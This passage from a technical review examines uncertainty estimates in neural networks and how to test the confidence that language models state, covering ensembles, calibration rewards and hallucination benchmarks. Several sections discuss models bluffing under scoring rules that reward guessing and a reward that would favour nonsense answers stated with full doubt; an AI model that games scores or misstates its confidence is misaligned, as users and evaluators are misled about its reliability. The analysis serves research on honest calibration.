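Jiménez and colleagues argue that an ensemble captures only the variation between training runs, because all its members train on the same data. The taxi results fit this explanation well. Seeds caused about 0.0096 of the total variation of 0.0129, and the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. The explanation fits the curve less well, because Jiménez and colleagues found that seeds caused most of the variation at almost every input there. An ensemble that captured all the seed variation should have given an estimate of more than half the total, but the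 actual estimate was a sixth. Differences in training length may account for part of the gap. The bootstrap ensemble's members did train on different samples, but its variance estimate was no higher than the ordinary ensemble's.

Bias was a larger omission. The ensemble's average bias of 0.147 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.022, about three times its reported epistemic variance.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. Their own results show that treating the estimates as lower bounds is unsafe for some methods. On the taxi trips, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's variance estimate was nearly nine times the variance found by retraining, and on the curve with 100 examples, the Laplace approximation's estimate was about 100 times the retraining variance.

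An auditor can look for bias with fresh outcomes. If the predicted mean is 0.5 too low throughout a region, a handful of outcomes will show it. If it is too low at some inputs and too high at their neighbors, as with the missed oscillations, the errors look like noise. Measuring the outcome twice for each input separates bias from noise. Half the average squared difference between the two measurements equals the noise variance, 0.01 in the earlier example, whatever the network predicts.

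Retraining also misses ignorance about facts that never appear in the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* calculates ensembles' estimates of ignorance in such cases. If a linear model fits its training data exactly, its weights keep their random starting values in any direction the data do not cover. The ensemble's standard deviation at a new input is then proportional to the scale of those starting values, so doubling the scale doubles the estimated ignorance. In other cases, training may lead every network to the best available prediction. If that prediction is 50% because the deciding fact is hidden, every network predicts 50% and the estimated ignorance is zero. In one of the paper's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by a factor of about 1,000 while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

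### What carries over from simulated data

In a simulation, the auditor knows the true probabilities and can draw as many fresh training sets as the available compute allows. As with the Neural Testbed, failures are more informative than successes, because a method that gives the wrong spread with one feature is unlikely to do better with thousands. Effects that follow from a formula also carry over to real data. For example, whenever a network learns its noise with the loss above, errors in its predicted mean will add to its noise estimate.

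The size of an error carries over much less reliably from one dataset to another. The Laplace approximation overstated the variance about a hundredfold on the curve with 100 examples, but by only 6% on the taxi trips. Its settings also differed between the two. The ensemble reported a sixth of the variance found by retraining on the curve and almost two thirds on the taxi trips.

The ranking of uncertainty methods may change even from one set of photographs to another. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. On nine of 13 tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of at most 0.5.

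An auditor can make a simulation more realistic by keeping the real inputs and drawing artificial labels from a trained classifier's predicted probabilities, which then serve as the true probabilities. This preserves the number of features and the gaps in the data. But a network of the same type as the classifier can represent those probabilities exactly, so the simulation leaves out the bias that arises when a learner can't represent the true probabilities.

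For the taxi trips, Jiménez and colleagues used the noise learned by five networks from all 1.2 million training trips as the true noise. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data learned an average variance of 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for the reference. This suggests that the smaller sample had little effect on the average noise estimate. But any bias shared by the five networks would also inflate the reference, so the agreement does not show that the learned noise is unbiased.

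### Substitute tests

Because the true epistemic part is unknown, most researchers judge estimates of it by their usefulness. They check whether the estimates are higher for unfamiliar inputs, whether they help choose which inputs to label next (active learning), or whether accuracy improves when the learner makes no prediction on its most uncertain inputs.

The usual versions of these tests depend only on how inputs rank by reported uncertainty. If a learner reports a standard deviation of 0.02 for every familiar scan and 0.03 for every unfamiliar one, it detects unfamiliar scans perfectly. Multiplying all its reports by ten would not change the result, so a good score cannot show that the reported standard deviations are the right size.

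The tests do not even favor the same order. Paplhám and colleagues set out the best possible score for each task:

| Task | Best possible score | How it can differ from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | How much more common the input is in the unfamiliar population than in the training population | An unfamiliar input can be easy to predict |
| Active learning | Expected fall in error across all inputs after adding the label | A label for a rare input may barely improve other predictions |
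| Rejecting errors | Label noise plus regret | A scan that the learner correctly gives a 50% chance scores high |
| Rejecting avoidable errors | Regret | None, if ignorance means regret |

For example, the learner might correctly predict a probability of 0.5 for scan A, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 and no regret. For scan B it predicts 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9, so its expected squared error is 0.18, half of it regret. A user who wants the fewest errors should reject A first because its expected error is larger, but B is the better choice for finding the learner's ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a user limits both total error and regret, the best rule ranks inputs by a weighted sum, (1 − w) × noise + w × regret, with w between ½ and 1. A ranks higher than B when w is below 0.64, and B ranks higher when w is above it.

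One study compared 14 methods on data sets with repeated human labels, using the annotators' votes as the true distribution. On CIFAR-10H, ranking the methods by how well they identified regret gave a very different order from ranking them by detection or active learning. Some methods came near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Identifying regret is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but its score also depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, so it would not reveal that every spread was ten times too wide.

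Other experiments show that a learner's stated uncertainty can be useful without being accurate. Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks got better at detecting unfamiliar images as λ decreased, down to the smallest value they tried, 0.0001. At that setting, the loss pushes the network's stated uncertainty toward what about 10,000 observations of each familiar image would justify, regardless of how many it has seen. The best setting for detection is therefore among the least credible as a measure of the network's ignorance.

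Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods were about as good at flagging misclassified ImageNet photographs as an ordinary network that outputs no spread. In their detection test on distorted photographs, the best method measured an image's distance from the training images. But it was also the only method trained on distortions of exactly the strength used in the test, and its lead disappeared when the strength changed.

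### When the two parts rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether the entropy formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Across 12 methods on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods. If one part is high whenever the other is, reporting both adds little to reporting one.

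Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic parts with human disagreement and estimated that this overlap accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Paplhám and colleagues disagree with that inference. If a predictor makes most of its errors on ambiguous inputs, the true parts are strongly correlated, and accurate estimates should be too. A set of coins proves that this can happen. If a Bayesian learner with a flat prior tosses each coin 98 times, its report for a coin with mean m has

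epistemic part = m(1−m)/101 and aleatoric part = 100m(1−m)/101.

The aleatoric part is exactly 100 times the epistemic part for every coin, so their rank correlation is 1 even though the learner has done everything right. The two parts can rank the coins differently only if the learner has more evidence about some coins than about others.

A high correlation is therefore not enough reason to reject a method. The estimate of 0.45 is also inconclusive, because errors in the models' estimates and in the human votes would tend to lower it. A better test changes the amount of evidence for some inputs and checks whether only the epistemic part changes. Mucsányi and colleagues report that the correlation fell little when they artificially added epistemic uncertainty to the data, which is stronger evidence against the formulas than the correlation itself.

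### Whether the distinction is sound

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Epistemic" can mean uncertainty about a network's weights, the mutual information, or the fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring. For a coin with a flat prior on its bias, the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is 0.193 nats. Unlimited tosses would reduce the learner's entropy by 0.693 nats if the coin always lands heads, and by nothing if it is fair. The mutual information is the average reduction over all the coins the learner considers possible, so it can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

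Bickford Smith and colleagues also found that mutual information was better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label, even though it tended to be a worse estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation is that mutual information tracks what the next label will reveal about the weights more closely than it tracks how unlimited data would affect the predictions. Instead of using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", they propose starting from a decision and its loss. Uncertainty is then the loss the learner expects from its best action, and the reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall given a specified kind of new data.

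Others object that where the boundary falls depends on the model, as in the earlier example of the die. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is meaningful only within a chosen model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* uses its example with a hidden fact to prove that the epistemic part cannot always be both the mutual information and the part that more training data removes. It proposes three categories: label noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different kind of data would remove.

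Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position* that separating label noise from the learner's ignorance does not help developers of language-model agents. Suppose a traveler asks an agent when the next train leaves but does not name a station. The uncertainty looks like noise as long as the question is fixed, but the agent can remove it by asking which station the traveler means.

Defenders of the distinction accept some of this. *JUCAL*, which calibrates both parts jointly, grants that measuring another feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but treats this as a change to the problem. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* responds to Wimmer and colleagues' criticism with separate measures for each label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. Paplhám and colleagues keep the two parts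 but ask researchers to name the decision an estimate should support.

The critics are right that "epistemic uncertainty" is too vague to test by itself. But once an auditor fixes the inputs and the source of the labels, each scan has a definite label noise, θ(1−θ), and the learner has a definite squared error, (m−θ)². The objection about agents is harder to answer, because an agent that can ask questions changes its own inputs.

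Specifying the new data also lets an auditor test part of the claim with one label per scan. Suppose a learner reports an average epistemic variance of 0.005. The auditor retrains it on ten times as many scans and compares the squared errors of the old and new predictions on the same fresh labels. The label noise cancels in the difference. If the average squared error falls by 0.015, the original regret was at least 0.015 on average, so the reported variance was too small. With 1,000 fresh labels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004. If the error does not fall, the learner may still be ignorant, because both versions can share the same bias.

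## Testing the confidence that language models state

A language model can state its confidence in an answer as a number ("80%") or in words ("probably"). An auditor compares the answer with a reference and labels it "right" or "wrong". The stated confidence is a first-order prediction of that label, so the calibration tests for binary labels apply unchanged.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model's particular answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the true probability that it is right is either 0 or 1. A confidence of 80% therefore describes the group of answers given that confidence, which is like the mixed population of clear breaks and clear non-breaks. The labels also depend on the grader. In one experiment, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a correct answer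 that was worded differently counted as wrong.

### Three things a stated confidence can match

A model's stated confidence might match its accuracy, meaning how often answers with that confidence are right. It might match the model's consistency, meaning how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. Or it might match an internal signal, which researchers usually look for with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. For each of the three invented models in the table, stated confidence matches only one of these.

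| Stated confidence | Share of answers that are right | Share of repeats that agree | Probe's estimate | What the stated confidence matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 90% for half the questions, 30% for the rest | Accuracy |
| 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | Consistency |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | 90% | Internal signal |

The model in the first row is calibrated but does not use some information that its network contains. The model in the second row has learned some false claims and repeats them every time. The questions in the third row are on an unfamiliar topic, where the probe no longer works.

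Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it doesn't know the answer, even when no single response shows this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model that is right 60% of the time can be calibrated by always stating 60% confidence, like the classifier that gives every patient the overall share of casts. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) therefore distinguish calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that always states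 60%, and 1 for a model that gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one.

Yona and colleagues review studies in which the AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To lower the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, this model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

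### Scores that reward guessing

Before testing a model's confidence, an auditor should find out what its training and evaluation rewarded. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right expects p − c(1−p) points from answering. This is positive when

p > c/(1+c).

With no penalty for wrong answers (c = 0), any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile, but with c = 1 the chance has to exceed 50%. Suppose a model is sure to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 points under either rule. If it guesses, its expected score is 64 points with no penalty, but only 64 − 36 = 28 with c = 1.

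Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give some. They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests teach them to bluff, and that a few extra tests for hallucination (plausible falsehoods) cannot offset the incentive that all the other tests create. The argument is sound, and the survey shows that the incentive is common, but neither shows how much of the models' guessing comes from it.

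Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but that penalty would put the threshold at 67%.)

An auditor can use these thresholds to test a model that never states a number. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 questions at a threshold of 50% and 500 of those 700 at 75%. If it follows the instructions well, between 50% and 75% of the 200 answers it dropped should be right. If 180 are right, the model withheld answers at the higher threshold that it had good reason to give. If only 60 are right, it guessed too freely at the lower one. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adjust answers to the threshold behavioral calibration.

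### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers often train models to reason with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher reward more likely. A standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. An alternative is to reward the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, such as minus its squared error. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is −p(1−p).

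This reward alone has a serious flaw. A nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 has no error, so it earns the maximum of 0, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average. The model would do best by giving nonsense and expressing complete doubt about it. Damani and colleagues remove this incentive by adding 1 for a right answer. The expected reward for honest confidence is then

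p − p(1−p) = p²,

so the model gains both from choosing the answer most likely to be right and from stating its true chance.

| Expected reward with honest confidence | Nonsense, p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Minus squared error alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 0 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 1 |

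The bonus for a right answer has to be large enough. If it were only half a point, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, and nonsense would beat any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Log loss, which has no upper limit, causes a similar problem. With a bonus of 1, nonsense beats any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right, and a larger bonus lowers that threshold but never to zero.

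Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

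| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after training on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier for the same answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
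| Linear probe for the same answers | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after training on correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone scored as if it had stated 100% confidence every time, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Stating 63% every time would have brought the calibration error to zero, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.03 did not require the model to know which of its answers were right. Squared error is a better guide. The model trained with the new reward had a squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.235 for stating 62% every time. Together with its AUROC of 0.69, this shows a real but moderate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the other sets, the calibration error of 0.21 is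 still large.

The probe's calibration error on HotpotQA was low, but it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration failed on the other datasets. Yona and colleagues take the poor generalization of probes as evidence that the information is often missing from the network. But the separate classifier was better at telling the same right and wrong answers apart, so the linear probe missed some usable information, and a failed probe can't show that a network contains no signal.

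By contrast, the probability that the network gave to the words of its answer ranked the answers best on HotpotQA but was far too high overall. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so the words are almost certain when it writes the answer down.

When they trained a model with their reward on mathematics problems, its calibration error on similar problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness alone. The model also became less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers in separate attempts. An auditor can check for such contradictions without labels. If a model gives one date with 80% confidence and a different date with 70% confidence when asked again, at least one of the numbers is too high.

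Researchers have since varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from correctness minus squared error and adds an auxiliary confidence in the reasoning, aiming for better calibration with little loss of accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a calibrated reward based on entropy. It compares this with a reward based on squared error alone, which it attributes to Damani and colleagues, although their reward also includes correctness. The simpler reward brings back the incentive to give nonsense answers if training with it can change the model's answers. Outperforming that reward would not show that the entropy reward is better than the one Damani and colleagues proposed.

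### Whether the wording matches the model's own answers

Other research compares a model's wording with its own confidence instead of its accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) reasoned that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge, for example by saying "I'm not sure, but I think". They measured the gap between how decisive each answer's wording was and how confident the model was in the claim, and found that the models of the time matched the two poorly.

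To test whether a model's stated confidence matches its consistency, an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly and measure the distribution of answers directly, which was not possible with the doctors' scans. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer, but only 12 of 20 repeats agree with it. The agreement rate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the stated confidence overstates the model's consistency by 2.7 standard errors, though the answer may still be right.

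The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the more likely one has a probability of 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. The model itself is the same at all three settings, so the auditor has to fix the temperature before comparing the probabilities with the model's wording. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of when models' wording reflects their confidence, used a temperature of 1 and separately measured how well that confidence matched accuracy.

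Researchers must convert an answer's wording into a number before they can compare it with a probability, and different methods may give different numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence that a phrase conveys as a Beta distribution, and measures faithfulness separately from calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to extract the hedges from each answer, but instructs it to skip phrases that mention dates or historical records. An answer that begins "According to records from 2020" would therefore count as unhedged. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that hedges depend heavily on context, and that readers may infer a level of confidence from them that the model's own confidence doesn't justify.

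Training can make a model's wording better match how consistent its answers are. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own sampled answers and trained the model on the result. They aimed to make the hedges reflect how much the answers vary without changing the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead adjusts the wording after the model has answered, and did better than methods that only change the prompt. Its most robust confidence signal requires asking the model several times, which takes a lot of compute.

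In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful wording is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because it depends only on the model's internal state. "I am uncertain" would mean that the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. The model would still state some falsehoods with confidence, which they accept as "honest mistakes". Faithful wording is a reasonable goal for honesty, but it does not warn users about errors that the model repeats consistently. It also equates the model's belief with the consistency of its answers, although training can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

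Whether hedges indicate errors matters more to users. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how models hedged when they were not asked for their confidence. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors carried no warning. The AUROC was only 0.56. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, so ignoring every hedged answer would have reduced a user's error rate only to about 40%.

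### Questions with several right answers

Consistency tests are based on the assumption that a model that can answer a question correctly will give the same answer each time. This fails if the question has several right answers. There are eight prime numbers below 20, so a model that names one of them at random will repeat its previous answer only one time in eight. A measure of variability would indicate great uncertainty, although the model is always right.

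An ambiguous question can have the opposite effect. If someone asks when "the war" ended, a model might assume the Second World War every time and look sure. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both effects. When questions had several valid answers, uncertainty scores rose for every method it tested, and right answers became harder to tell from wrong ones. When questions were underspecified, the scores were lower than for questions the model got wrong. The methods worked best when each question was clear and had a single answer.

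*Wrong with Confidence* also found that models' wording was a poor guide to whether a question was ambiguous. When a question left out what it referred to and the model answered anyway, 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The models hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to fully specified questions, a difference that chance could explain. They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers to the underspecified questions.

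Clarifying a question helps show why a model's answers to it vary. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to judge whether the variation came from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. After clarification, the answers varied much less when the second model had identified an unclear question as the source, and about as much as before when it had identified missing knowledge. The method may overlook questions where the model makes the same unstated assumption every time, because the answers then don't reveal that another reading exists.

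For questions with several right answers, an auditor can use the comparison that Johnson and colleagues applied to the digits of π. A model that knows the primes below 20 has no reason to change its probabilities after seeing that another answer was "7", but a model guessing a birthday should give a date a much higher probability after seeing it as somebody else's answer to the same question.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing which questions are ambiguous also makes it easier to predict errors from uncertainty scores. But its models need training data in which ambiguous questions are marked, and it tested only English text. An auditor without such labels can report results for clear, single-answer questions separately, so that other questions don't distort them.

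### How often leading models guess

The best-known current figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025). Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In the original test, a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

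The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The denominator contains every question the model did not get fully right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the leaderboard for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

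The rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. That share follows approximately from the published figures, leaving partly right answers aside:

| Model | Right, share of all questions | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | About 57% | About 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 48 | 50% | About 21% |
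| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 54 | 11% | About 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 46 | 4% | About 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, yet a smaller share of its answers are wrong. Fable answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer in the denominator of its hallucination rate. The models still differ in how they handle questions they cannot answer. The Gemini models abstain on most of them, while Fable and Opus give wrong answers to at least half.

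Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question. It should answer them all, since answering raises its expected net score whenever that chance is above 50%. The 10% it gets wrong are the only questions in the denominator, so its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that knows nothing and always abstains has a rate of 0%. On the leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

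A model can lower its score on Artificial Analysis' overall index by answering more questions correctly. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Suppose a model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong and abstains on 9%. If it replaces some abstentions with right answers and reaches 80%, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, because the 12% it got wrong is now divided by the 20% it didn't get right, instead of 21%. Its overall score gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination.

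None of these figures tests stated confidence, because the benchmark collects no probabilities and counts a hedged answer as an attempt like any other. It also asks each question only once, so it cannot measure consistency. Its 3,000 questions could support a calibration test if Artificial Analysis asked for a probability with each answer. Detecting a five-point gap near 50% takes roughly 780 labels per group, so there would be enough questions for three groups of answers with different stated confidences.
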